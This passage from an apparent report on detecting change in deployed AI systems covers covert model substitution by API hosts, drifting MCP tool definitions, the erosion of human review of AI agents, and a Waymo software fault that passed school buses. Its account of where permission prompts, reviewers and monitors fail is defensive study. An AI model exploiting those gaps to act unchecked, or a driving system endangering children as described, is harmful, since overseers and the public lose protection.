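In a trial on 53 endpoints, Chauvin and colleagues collected 50 reference answers for each of up to five border inputs and then three new answers a day for 23 days. A prompt that splits evenly between two answers gives three identical answers a quarter of the time by chance, so they averaged over the prompts and counted only differences that lasted at least four days. They found eight changes. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of them, in which the host redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different one on 29 January. On altered models in the laboratory, the method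 reached an AUROC of 0.90, somewhat below log-probability tracking, and cost $2.20 a year. The best rival that used only text reached 0.88 and cost $67 a year.

Both methods treat every change as a reason for an alarm, even a harmless one. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) ask only whether the provider is secretly answering some requests with a cheaper model. An honest provider may choose its own temperature, discourage repetition or add a default system prompt, and a useful test should not flag these changes.

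Their method needs a copy of the advertised model's weights. The auditor sends 200 ordinary prompts and uses the copy to calculate how surprising each answer is. For every token, the surprise s is the negative logarithm of its probability. The copy also supplies the surprise H that it would expect on average at that point, and the variance V. The score of a whole answer is

z = Σ(s − H) / √ΣV

An honest host's settings tend to shift the scores of all the answers together, and the auditor removes most of that shift by choosing the temperature at which the scores balance around zero. If another model is answering, individual answers still stand out after this correction. The auditor counts the answers with a z-score above 3 and compares that number with the counts from the real model under 16 to 19 legitimate settings.

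Mei and colleagues tried this on 26 endpoints that they judged honest, and the highest false alarm rate was 6.9%. When a cheaper model answered 10% of requests, the audit detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of model and request type. The most important exception was the closest substitute, the previous release of the same Qwen model. On long answers from the developer's own platform, the audit detected this substitute at most 7% of the time, even when it answered a quarter of the requests.

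The tolerance also covers only settings that the auditor has thought of. When the researchers left out the settings that discourage repetition, the false alarm rate for the model developer's own endpoint rose to 27%. A legitimate change can also harm customers. A default system prompt is a legitimate choice, but the one that Anthropic added to Claude Code in April 2026 made the tool worse. A test like API-TAIL might catch something like the stray Thai characters, which make single answers look strange, but miss a prompt that makes every answer shorter. Customers of Claude could not run the test anyway, because they do not have the weights. A bank or hospital that rents a closed model can use only border inputs, its own benchmark or both.

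### Changes that a fixed set of prompts cannot reveal

Running a canary evaluation more often shortens the delay and averages out the noise, but it still uses the same prompts. The chatbot would keep scoring 90% on the shop's January questions while its accuracy on real customers' questions fell to 77.5%.

The shop can easily close that gap if it keeps separate scores for clothing and electronics and counts how often each comes up in live traffic. Recalculating the average with the current shares gives 77.5%. This correction works for any kind of question already in the set, but not for new ones, such as questions about battery recalls, because the shop has no score to reweight for them.

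A change in the correct answers is worse, because the evaluation can then reward the wrong behaviour. If a shop cuts its return period from 30 days to 14, the stored answer for a request on day 20 is still "approve", so a chatbot that keeps applying the old rule still scores 95%. Once somebody corrects the chatbot, its replies no longer match the stored answers on most of the 20% of requests that the new rule affects. Its score falls to 77%, and the canary raises an alarm on the day the problem is fixed. Only a person who knows about the new policy can update the answers.

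The way people use a system can also change while their words stay the same. Claude Code's memory bug depended on how long a person stayed away from the keyboard, so adding more prompts without a pause would not have exposed it. Engineers can extend the test only to conditions that somebody has already identified. For example, they can now add a pause, and they can have the test call live tools instead of using stored copies of their replies, which gives it some chance of encountering a change in an outside tool.

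No prompt set can measure what happens after the model answers. If the shop's customers begin to trust the chatbot enough to stop checking their refunds, or if four of the six reviewers move to other work, the model still receives the same test questions and gives the same answers. The score in December can match January's exactly, even though a wrong answer is now much more likely to go uncaught.

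## Agent tools that change after they are approved

In June, an update at the payment company, which the shop did not control, caused the shop's refund tool to start paying out small sums. AI agents, which are models that act by calling tools, increasingly depend on outside software like this. Many find and use their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers one or more tools. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) counted 21,643 MCP servers in the public registry in August 2026.

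Before an agent can use a tool, the host (the app that runs the agent) asks the server for a list of its tools and passes the list to the model. In the current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), each entry has a name, a plain-language description and an input schema, which sets out the fields the tool accepts. The specification's example is a tool named get_weather with one required field, location. If a user asks about the weather in New York, the model produces a call with the tool's name and the argument "New York". The host sends the call to the server, where other software determines which version of the tool runs it.

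The call does not identify the version of the tool that the model read about. The server may change its list of tools at any time, and the specification recommends, but does not require, that it notify subscribed clients. The public registry can't provide the missing information, because none of the 72,606 version records Kraishan collected from it contains a tool definition.

### How often tools change

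For *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 1,869 remote servers every week for three months. The share that worked fell from 72.7% in the first week to 52.0% in the twelfth. The researchers attribute the decline mainly to updates that made servers incompatible with other software. They found the servers by searching a hosting platform for keywords, so abandoned hobby projects may also account for part of the decline. If failures were independent, an agent with three working servers in the first week would have had at most a 37% chance that all three still worked in the twelfth.

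A server that stops working usually produces an error message, but a changed tool may not. Liu and colleagues compared the first and latest published versions of 515 servers. Developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and withdrawn another 22.1%, or 54.6% in total. The most common change was a rewritten description.

Kraishan found similar instability in the registry. Of 8,900 servers with more than one version, 51.1% had changed their description, software packages or network address. 370 servers (4.2%) had kept their registered name, but their address now pointed to a different host. This may only mean that the owner switched hosting companies, but MCP does not alert people who have already installed the server. An owner or an intruder could also change a tool to harm its users.

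### How agents performed with changed tools

To test the effect on agents, Liu and colleagues used a language model to help write 201 tasks for 123 servers with 1,272 tools. One task was to find a morning train from Beijing to Shanghai and add it to a travel plan. Claude Opus 4.5 then simulated the servers' developers. In each round, it made one of 11 kinds of change to a server's code, all of which the researchers had seen in real updates. It was instructed to keep the existing functions working. Twelve models attempted the tasks with the original servers and with the versions produced after three and five rounds of changes. Another model scored how fully they completed each task, from 1 to 10.

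After five rounds, GPT-5.4's average score had fallen 13.7%, from 7.23 to 6.24, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's had fallen 14.4%, from 7.22 to 6.18. Claude Opus 4.6's fell only 5.3%, a drop small enough that chance may explain part of it. The weakest models barely changed, probably because their scores were low to begin with. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, went from 3.84 to 3.93.

Adding a tool lowered scores by 0.96 points on average, even though the existing tools stayed the same. Removing one lowered them by only 0.13, and rewriting a tool's description lowered them by 0.81. In the train task, a reworded field description included an instruction to look up station codes first. The agent then searched two stations instead of the whole city, and its score fell from perfect to 5.

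In these results, agents did worse with altered tools on tasks written for the originals. Each run started afresh with the current definitions, so the results do not show that models keep using tools the old way after a change. The researchers had also discarded tasks that the original tools could not solve, which favours the originals.

A check with 50 real older versions found similar gaps of 12.3% for GPT-5.4, 11.7% for Sonnet 4.6 and 4.1% for Opus 4.6. But the agents did worse on the older versions, so the check supports the idea that a mismatch between task and tools is harmful, not that updates make tools worse. The benchmark also leaves out servers that need an access key, which Liu and colleagues say usually change more often.

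MCPEvol-Bench measures task success, not alignment, and a task can appear to succeed while its tools do something wrong. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaced some of an agent's tools with versions that returned wrong values. The wrong values reached 15 of 16 tasks, yet the agent's measured success rate stayed at 100%.

### The same call under two versions

A call can also succeed and do the opposite of what the user wanted. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (Kim and Kang, 2026) demonstrates this with the MCP server of GitHub, a site where programmers store code in repositories. The server's create_repository tool has an optional field, "private". Until June 2026, a call that omitted this field created a public repository. SamMorrowDrums (2026), the developer who changed this, warned in *fix(repos): default create_repository to private when visibility omitted* that agents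 could unintentionally expose source code and its history. Since version 1.4, which GitHub (2026) published on 17 June, the same call creates a private repository.

The failure can happen as follows:

1. The host asks for the list of tools, and a copy of the server running version 1.4 answers. Its definition gives "true" as the default for "private".
2. The user asks for a private repository named project-x. The model omits "private", because the default already does what the user wants. The call contains only the tool's name and the name project-x.
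3. The host holds the call until a person approves it.
4. Meanwhile, the operator returns the server to version 1.3. Alternatively, the operator is still upgrading, and the call reaches a copy that runs version 1.3.
5. Version 1.3 accepts the same call and creates a public repository.

The model made no mistake, and the person approved exactly the call that ran. Kim and Kang confirmed the difference with both official releases, using a local recorder in place of GitHub to avoid creating real repositories. They also ran two copies of each version behind a load balancer, a program that spreads requests among servers. Every call formed under version 1.4 that reached version 1.3 without the field produced a request for a public repository.

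If the load balancer chooses a copy at random for each request, and a share p of the copies runs version 1.4, the chance of this combination is

p(1 − p)

The rate of version mismatches is 25% halfway through an upgrade and almost 5% in a canary release that gives the new version 5% of the traffic. In Kim and Kang's test, sending all of a client's requests to one copy prevented the mismatch. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) describes how the July 2026 revision of MCP removes the session identifier that could tie requests together, which makes this routing harder to arrange.

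Notifying the host of a change may not affect a call that is already waiting for permission. In another experiment, Kim and Kang used a made-up tool with an optional recipient and changed the default recipient while the host was waiting for permission. The server sent a notice, but the host left the waiting calls unchanged, and all 12 went to the new recipient.

These experiments show that the failure can happen, but they don't measure how often it does. An ordinary upgrade would cause the reverse mismatch on GitHub, where a call formed under version 1.3 would create a private repository when the user expected a public one, which is inconvenient but exposes nothing. The harmful case requires both a call that omits the field and either a rollback or a mixture of versions.

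### Different behaviour behind an identical description

GitHub changed the tool's definition along with its behaviour, so a careful reader could have noticed. Kim and Kang found other cases in which the relevant definitions were identical:

- An older release of a reference server for Git, a program that tracks changes to code, created a file in response to a request that a newer release refused.
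- DBHub, a server for databases, altered a database in one release even though it was in read-only mode. A later release refused the same call.
- A server named OpenClaw listed another session's task after the agent reconnected. The call was the same, but it reached a different session from the one in which the model had formed it.

The shop's refund tool could change in the same way. It might at first open a request for staff and later pay the customer immediately, and the description "submits a refund" would be accurate in both cases. The description would not prompt the model to use the tool more cautiously after the change, and a pre-release test that simulated the tool would not reveal the change.

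### What each defence would catch

The main defences check the tool's definition, make the call less ambiguous, test the tool's behaviour, or control which version of the tool runs. The table shows how they apply to three changes.

| Defence | GitHub call formed under 1.4 reaches 1.3 | Tool gains a powerful new field | Refund tool starts paying at once, with the same definition |
|---|---|---|---|
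| Pin the definition | Only if the host sees the 1.3 definition in time | Yes | No |
| State every argument | Yes | No | No |
| Make scheduled test calls | Only if a test reaches the 1.3 copy | No, if old calls work as before | Only if a test checks for a payment |
| Bind the call to its version | Yes | No | Only for calls already waiting |

### Pinning definitions and versions

To pin a tool's definition, the host computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the text, when the user approves the tool. If the hash later changes, the host can ask for approval again. Hashing takes little compute and catches every change to the part of the definition it covers, including harmless ones.

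*SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) examined 604 releases of 39 public servers from January 2025 to September 2026 and counted how often different rules would have prompted a user to approve an existing tool again.

| The host asks again when | Requests for approval |
|---|---|
| Anything in the definition changes | 2,004 |
| The input schema changes | 1,197 |
| The schema may allow something new | 645 |
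| Old calls might stop working | 617 |

Changes to a description or title alone caused 807 of the 2,004 alarms. At most 15 third-party servers produced 1,895 of the alarms, or about six a month per server. A release that changes many tools counts as one alarm per tool, so a host that grouped alarms by release would interrupt its users less often.

Ameur and colleagues proposed the rule with 645 requests. Its value is clearest in an update to Desktop Commander, a tool that runs commands on a user's computer. The update added a field for choosing the shell, the program that interprets each command. All the old calls still worked, so a compatibility check would have accepted the update without requesting approval. But a user who had approved commands for one shell had not agreed to let the agent choose another. Compatibility checks would have passed 412 changes that allowed something new.

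Most of those changes were probably harmless. The researchers judged that at least 76 added or widened a field that affects what an action targets, where data goes or how a command runs. If only those 76 deserved a person's attention, a user who pinned whole definitions would read about 26 alarms for each one that mattered, compared with between eight and nine under the narrower rule. Ameur and colleagues warn that even the narrower rule's 645 requests encourage people to approve without reading.

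Their narrower rule would also miss some changes that a full pin would flag. For example, a developer might change a tool's behaviour but edit only the description in its definition. Neither method would detect a change in behaviour that left the definition identical.

Few users have even the noisier protection. Ameur and colleagues examined eight products, including Claude Code, the code editor VS Code and MCP's own software development kits. They could determine the behaviour of six, and none of those required new approval when a tool's schema became more permissive. One, the Vercel AI SDK, can report changed tools, but only if a developer turns on that check.

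An operator can also pin the software itself by specifying an exact release. *Scanning the Harness* (2026) found that 24.5% of 1,063 coding-agent setups with MCP included a package with no fixed version, so reinstalling it could silently bring in a different version. Pinning a server's version does not pin the packages it depends on, unless the operator also records their exact versions in a lockfile. Users of a remote server can't pin its version because somebody else runs it.

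Pinning software to one version delays good updates as well as bad ones. An operator who had pinned GitHub's server at version 1.3 would still have the default that exposes code by accident, and the older Git and DBHub releases have faults that later releases fixed.

### Explicit arguments

A much simpler defence for GitHub is to include "private: true" in every call, so that both versions create a private repository. This adds a few words to each call, and a developer can request it in the system prompt.

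Stating a safe value in the call works only if the field exists and every version obeys it. Kim and Kang found a similar change of default in Microsoft's server for its Azure cloud. The newer release blocks access from the public internet unless the call allows it, but the older release ignored the field, so stating a value would have given no protection there. In a separate trial, a prompt told the model to state safe values, and nine of 16 completed calls still reached a different release from the one the model had read about. The stated values kept their meaning, but the prompt could not control which version ran the call.

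### Scheduled test calls

A canary evaluation can test tools as well as models. Chen and colleagues recorded the answers of 59 tools on 16 real servers and repeated the same calls eleven times over eleven weeks. Seven tools gave different answers even though the servers' version numbers had not changed.

None of the seven changes was evidence of malice. Three were in weather tools whose content had been updated. Three others appeared after a reinstallation because a package the tools relied on had moved to a new major version, which altered their error messages. The last was in a recommender for Amazon's cloud documentation, whose answers drifted gradually from the recorded ones and reached the maximum distance on the researchers' scale after 55 days.

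Test calls can detect changes behind an identical definition, which pinning cannot. But they find only what they trigger. If a change affects a share φ of possible inputs, the chance that at least one of m random test calls encounters it is

1 − (1 − φ)^m

Detecting a change that affects one input in 20 with 95% probability takes 59 calls, and detecting one that affects one input in 100 takes 299. These figures assume that a tool normally gives the same answer to the same input every time, but 16 of the 59 real tools did not.

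In the experiment with altered tools, Chen and colleagues also had a checking program test each tool before the agent relied on it. With this check, the number of tasks that received wrong values fell from 15 to 9. The remaining errors came from two tools whose test calls never triggered the change, so repeating those calls would not have helped. A full check required up to 512 calls per tool, which could take minutes on a slow remote server. The program also blocks legitimate updates until somebody records new answers.

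Some tools are hard to test safely. A canary cannot create a public repository every hour, and each test of the refund tool might pay out real money. The shop would need a test account that behaves exactly like the real one, and would have to check that account's balance, because the tool could return "refund accepted" both before and after the June update.

### Binding a call to its version

Kim and Kang's own defence addresses tools that change after the model forms a call but before the call runs. The host keeps a signed record of the tool version that the model read about. It sends this record with the call, where the model cannot see or alter it. A gateway, a program between the host and the servers, then delivers the call only to that version.

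If the operator has retired that version, Kim and Kang let the gateway use one replacement version, provided that an analysis of the replacement's source code shows that this particular call will stay within what the user approved. Refusing all such calls would block harmless ones too. The host must record the replacement when the model forms the call, so that a later decision cannot widen an old approval.

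Kim and Kang compared their method with simpler policies on six calls formed under version 1.4 of GitHub's server, after retiring that version and leaving only 1.3. Three calls specified "private: true" and three omitted the field. Requiring the exact version blocked all six calls, as did rejecting version 1.3 altogether. Accepting version 1.3 for every call completed all six but made three repositories public. Kim and Kang's method completed the three calls that specified "private: true" and blocked the others, which then had to be replaced with new calls that needed fresh approval.

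A specialist must describe in advance how each tool's code leads to its effects before the analysis can be used. Kim and Kang wrote these descriptions for four tools and tested them on 32 releases. The descriptions worked unchanged on 29 releases, and the other three needed human review because the developers had reorganised the code. On a single machine, the checks added less than a millisecond per call. On several machines, they added about 10 milliseconds per call when calls were sent one at a time. With 32 calls at once, the multi-machine system handled 63% as many calls in the same time as it did without the checks. If the database of versions fails, the gateway stops sending calls.

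Binding protects only calls that already exist when the tool changes. Once the shop's payment company updates its refund tool, the chatbot writes each new call for the new version, and the gateway correctly delivers it. The gateway also needs a reliable way to identify the version behind an address, which an outside company may not provide. In that case, the shop would have to learn of the June update from the payment company's announcements or its own bank statements.

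## When the people supervising the system change

Over the year, the shop went from six refund reviewers to two. No test of the chatbot or its tools would have shown this change. Human supervision is part of the deployment context, though NIST's human-factors category barely covers it. An organisation can also lose supervision more gradually, when the remaining supervisors fall out of practice or get into the habit of approving.

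### Polish endoscopists without their AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes any adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools can mark suspicious spots on the screen, but the doctor still has to judge them and notice what the software misses. The standard measure of how well doctors find adenomas is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one.

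Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021. The centres were in a trial that used the tool only on some days, so the same doctors kept doing some colonoscopies without it. The researchers compared these unassisted colonoscopies with those from the three months before the tool arrived. They excluded the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after its arrival, when doctors were still getting used to it.

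The detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had 28 years of experience on average.

With the tool switched on, the rate was 25.3%. A centre that compared only its AI days with its other days would have credited the tool with a gain of 2.9 points, even though both rates were below the old one. This is the refreshed hospital baseline again: the comparison group had moved too. (The gap between 25.3% and the old rate could be chance, once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients and doctors.)

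The main objection is that the caseload also changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggested that tired or hurried doctors might have found fewer adenomas with or without AI. The later patients were also slightly younger, and younger people have fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for sex and for whether patients were over 60, and the fall in detection remained. But they did not know why 37% of the patients had come for a colonoscopy, and they had no comparison centres that became busier without adopting AI.

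Osmani also doubted that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might only have changed their habits. The effect on patients is the same either way, but the remedy differs, because a habit may reverse quickly while a lost skill needs retraining. The number of advanced adenomas (the kind most likely to become cancer) found per colonoscopy barely changed, from 0.062 before to 0.063 after. But these are so rare that the study could not rule out a rise or fall of nearly half.

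Later studies have not found the same fall. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed one Japanese centre for three years, with AI in half of its endoscopy units. Among the 4,712 patients analysed, matched so that the two groups were similar, detection without AI did not decline. However, an editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), notes that developers of the AI system were on the research team. Ordinary practice over the three years could also have hidden some loss.

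*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) describes a Norwegian study in which 13 doctors worked without AI, then with it, then without it again, for 5,013 colonoscopies in total. The doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 29.7% of colonoscopies before using AI and in 30.0% after they stopped using it. For the six experienced doctors, the rate went from 28.3% to 27.2%, though the margin of error allows for a fall to about 23%. Some of the loss in Poland may have been in detecting smaller polyps, which this measure leaves out.

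Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may last only while doctors are using AI in their other colonoscopies. That would explain why their result differs from the Polish one, but not why the Japanese result does, because the Japanese doctors also alternated between colonoscopies with and without AI. So far, one study has found a loss and two have not. Budzyń and colleagues, replying to letters about their paper, called it hypothesis-generating and asked for proper trials. That seems right, but a hospital can measure its own doctors' performance without waiting for those trials.

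### Approval habits in Claude Code

Programmers supervise AI agents many times an hour, which makes changes in their habits easier to measure. In early 2026, Claude Code asked the user before each action by default, but users could turn on automatic approval. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

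Interruptions increased as well. People with around 10 sessions interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in about 9%. A turn is one stretch of work between a user's message and the point where Claude stops. Anthropic interprets the two trends together as a change of strategy, in which new users check each step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong. The Decoder gave the increase less weight, reporting that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

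The more hopeful reading calls for caution. If experienced users' turns contain twice as many actions as new users' turns, experienced users who interrupt 9% of turns are still interrupting less often per action than new users. Anthropic does not break down turn length by experience, though the longest turns across all users nearly doubled in three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45. Many interruptions also have little to do with catching mistakes. In a sample that Claude itself classified, 32% of interruptions supplied missing context or corrections, and 17% came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

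The comparison also mixes people who changed with people who were different from the start. It covers accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time the study appeared in February had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have trusted the tool more from their first week.

Independent data suggest that programmers are still paying attention, at least to problems they can see. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions with Claude Code and other coding agents from open-source developers who had agreed to share them. Counting only interruptions would miss most of the users' supervision, because they interrupted in 4.5% of turns but pushed back afterwards in another 45.7%, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting that something had failed.

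Over eight months, the share of sessions in which the agent wrote more than 99% of the final code rose from under 20% to over 50%. Code from these sessions introduced 3.8 times as many security vulnerabilities per line as code that people wrote themselves. Unlike a crash, a security hole usually produces no symptoms for users to complain about.

The most direct evidence of how much protection approvals provided comes from an experiment in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. During each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

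Part of that decline may reflect who the testers were, since those who clicked through prompts quickly would reach 50 sooner. They may also have been less careful than they would be with their own code, because deleting a file in the test environment did no harm. And Anthropic was promoting a product, an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands. Still, real users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them, so they were evidently willing to say no when the question seemed worth reading.

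If people who approve each command by hand catch one dangerous command in seven, switching to automatic approval removes less protection than it appears to. But users who supervise by interrupting the system still need to catch a larger share than that, and we can't tell whether they do by counting interruptions. A better test would be to insert a dangerous action into an automatically approved session and check whether the user stops it.

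On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made the automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans. Software now reviews most actions for those users, so a company that relied on its programmers to approve each command may need to revisit that assumption.

### One operator in Uber's test cars

In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software had detected her but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. The operator was in the car to step in when the software failed like this, but was looking at a phone.

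Some months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of people in each car from two to one. In 2019, the US National Transportation Safety Board gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause. Among the contributing factors, it listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks, its poor oversight of operators and its lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works.

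A camera in the car recorded the operator, but the board found that Uber rarely reviewed the recordings and that removing the second operator had made this weak oversight worse. A second operator might have noticed the phone at once. After the crash, Uber put two people in each car again.

Someone at Uber decided on a particular day to cut staffing, so the change could be detected without statistics, unlike a slow loss of attention.

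### Periodic unassisted work

The most direct way to detect a loss of skill is to have people do some of the work without AI. In a letter with the same title as the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend that hospitals schedule periods with the AI off, in routine work or in simulation, and track performance with and without it separately. They do not regard every loss of skill as harmful, because doctors who leave part of a task to a reliable tool may spend the time on something more useful. They consider this reliance unsafe only if doctors can no longer cope when the tool fails or misleads them.

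Measuring a decline this way requires a baseline from before the AI arrived and a large number of patients. By the formula for canary tests, an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4% requires about 820 unassisted colonoscopies in each period. The four Polish centres together did 648 in three months, or about 34 per doctor. At that rate, a single doctor would take about six years to do 820. The method can therefore detect a decline across a department, but rarely in an individual doctor.

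Patients may be worse off on days without AI. In the Norwegian trial, AI raised detection among inexperienced doctors from 31.9% to 39.5% and made no significant difference for experienced ones, so the inexperienced doctors' patients would be affected more. The shop could do the equivalent with little effort by having reviewers decide a few dozen refund requests a month before seeing the chatbot's answer.

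### Seeded errors

A seeded error is a mistake that someone plants on purpose, with a known right answer, to see whether the reviewers catch it. Anthropic's swapped command was one. The share they catch gives an estimate of how many real errors they miss:

real errors present ≈ real errors found × (seeds planted / seeds caught)

Suppose the shop's chatbot makes 10,000 refund decisions a month. In January, the six reviewers read all of them, and in December, the remaining two read 500. In both months, a manager slips 40 wrong decisions into the reviewers' pile.

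| | January | December |
|---|---|---|
| Real decisions read | 10,000 | 500 |
| Real errors found | 340 | 11 |
| Error rate from the reviews alone | 3.4% | 2.2% |
| Seeds caught | 34 of 40 | 22 of 40 |
| Estimated real errors in the pile | 400 | 20 |
| Estimated error rate | 4% | 4% |
| Estimated errors nobody corrects | 60 | 389 |

The reviewers report errors in 2.2% of decisions instead of 3.4%, which would look like an improvement in the chatbot if the shop had no seeds. The seeds let the shop see that the chatbot is as unreliable as before and that the reviewers now catch 55% of the errors in the decisions they read, down from 85%. The last row also includes the 9,500 decisions that nobody read in December, which account for most of the damage, assuming the same error rate.

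What the seeds measure therefore depends on where the manager plants them. Seeds in the reviewers' pile measure how attentively the reviewers read it. If the manager had scattered the 40 seeds among all 10,000 decisions, the reviewers would have caught about 34 in January and about one in December. Those counts would measure the whole process, but they wouldn't show whether reviewers had read the missed seeds carelessly or not read them at all.

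Forty seeds are enough to reveal a fall from 85% to 55%, but detecting a fall from 85% to 75% would take about 250 seeds in each period. The December estimate of 20 real errors is also rough, because it is based on only the 11 that the reviewers found. The method also assumes that the seeds are about as hard to spot as real errors. If the manager plants obvious errors, such as refunds far above the purchase price, the reviewers will look better than they are.

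At two minutes per decision, reviewing 40 seeds takes 80 minutes a month, plus the time to write them. The shop also has to make sure an uncaught seed never pays out. Anthropic avoided this problem by changing only the text of the prompt, so approving the prompt ran nothing dangerous.

The seeds also change the reviewers' job by tripling the number of errors in December's pile, from 20 to 60. People who see errors more often may watch for them more carefully. This helps while it lasts, but it makes the test overstate how well they would do without seeds. Planting fewer seeds each week and adding up the results over several months would disturb the work less but lengthen the detection delay. Reviewers may also resent being tricked, so it seems wise to tell them that seeds exist but not when they are planted.

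### Override rates and review times

Most organisations already log how often people overrule an AI system and how long they take to decide. These figures take almost no extra work to collect, cover every decision and can be plotted directly on a CUSUM chart.

A falling override rate can mean that the system has improved or that the person supervising it is paying less attention. Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per Claude Code session, while the tool's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The higher success rate makes improvement a plausible explanation for the fall, which would otherwise have been ambiguous. Baumann and colleagues found that users kept 65% of the agent's lines in sessions where it wrote nearly everything, compared with 56% in sessions where they shared the writing. The researchers could not tell whether the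 code was better or the users were less demanding.

Review times give some evidence of whether reviewers read what they approve. If a refund request includes three messages and a photograph, a reviewer who approves it in four seconds has probably not read it. A long review time is weaker evidence, because the reviewer may have been doing something else. Once managers set a target for review time, staff can meet it by leaving requests open without reading them, and some will object to being timed. These statistics are best used to decide when to plant more deliberate errors for reviewers to catch.

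### A list of monitored assumptions

Some changes in supervision can be detected without measurement, as long as somebody knows that they matter. When the shop approves its chatbot in January, it can write down its assumptions about people and policies, and what would prompt a new review.

| Assumption in January | Where to check | Review again if |
|---|---|---|
| Six people review refunds | Staff rota | Fewer than five remain |
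| They read every decision | Review log | They read under 90% in any week |
| They catch most errors | 40 seeds a month | They catch fewer than 28 |
| No refund is paid before staff approve it | Test account, bank statements | One is |
| Customers have 30 days to return goods | Returns policy | The period changes |

Setting the thresholds takes some arithmetic. A team that still catches 85% of errors has less than a 1% chance of catching fewer than 28 seeded errors in a given month, while a team that has slipped to 55% has about a 96% chance. Under the shop's list, a new review would have been due as soon as the second reviewer left, long before anyone noticed a rise in bad refunds.

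A similar list at Uber could have included "two people in each car" and "supervisors watch the recordings", and the first would have stopped being true on the day of the staffing cut. At the Polish centres, an entry for the number of colonoscopies per week would have drawn attention to the busier schedule in January 2022. That would have given the centres a reason to check detection rates while the change was happening, although it wouldn't have settled whether AI or workload was to blame.

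Writing such a list takes an afternoon. The reviews it triggers take more time, and many will find nothing wrong, so a manager who is short of staff will be tempted to lower the threshold from five reviewers to two. The list also covers only what its writers thought of, and few people would have written "reviewers do not get bored" in January.

The organisation that uses the system has to keep the list itself, because the model's developer usually can't see who is supervising. Anthropic acknowledges that a person may later check the results of an agent that seems to act alone in Anthropic's own data. At the shop, the manager who moves four reviewers to other work may never have heard of the list, so the check is more likely to happen if the form for moving staff includes a question about whether they review the chatbot.

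## Incident reports from robotaxis, medical devices and AI laboratories

In September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a stopped school bus while children were getting off, and a video of it spread online. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation on 17 October. NHTSA's opening summary, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), lists one media report and no reports from the manufacturer. The agency thought earlier cases were likely because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

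The Atlanta incident also prompted the school district in Austin, Texas, to check its own records. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that all 519 of the district's buses have cameras that record vehicles passing while the stop arm is out. In FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, the district's assistant police chief says that bus drivers had reported nothing about Waymo. The recordings showed illegal passes going back to the first week of classes in August. NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* reports that the district had counted 12 illegal passes by October and 19 by 20 November.

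Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) attributes the cars' errors around school buses to a software release that came out on 20 August and reached most of the fleet in mid-September. The cars already had a feature that stopped them from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. The release changed how they predicted what other road users would do, and the software in some cars wrongly determined that they were blocking a school bus and should move.

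Waymo's own monitoring flagged a case of the problem on 22 September, and engineers studying a rise in such events found the cause in October. Waymo installed a fix between 5 and 17 November and filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles in December. It knew of no collisions. It linked 12 citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November, but did not link at least seven of Austin's 19 violations to it.

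### Whether the fix worked

On 20 November, the district's lawyers wrote to Waymo that five violations had happened since 5 November, when the company gave its assurance that new software was in place. In the letter, Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), they demanded that Waymo stop driving during the hours when buses run. Waymo refused, and in December it still considered its fixes sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

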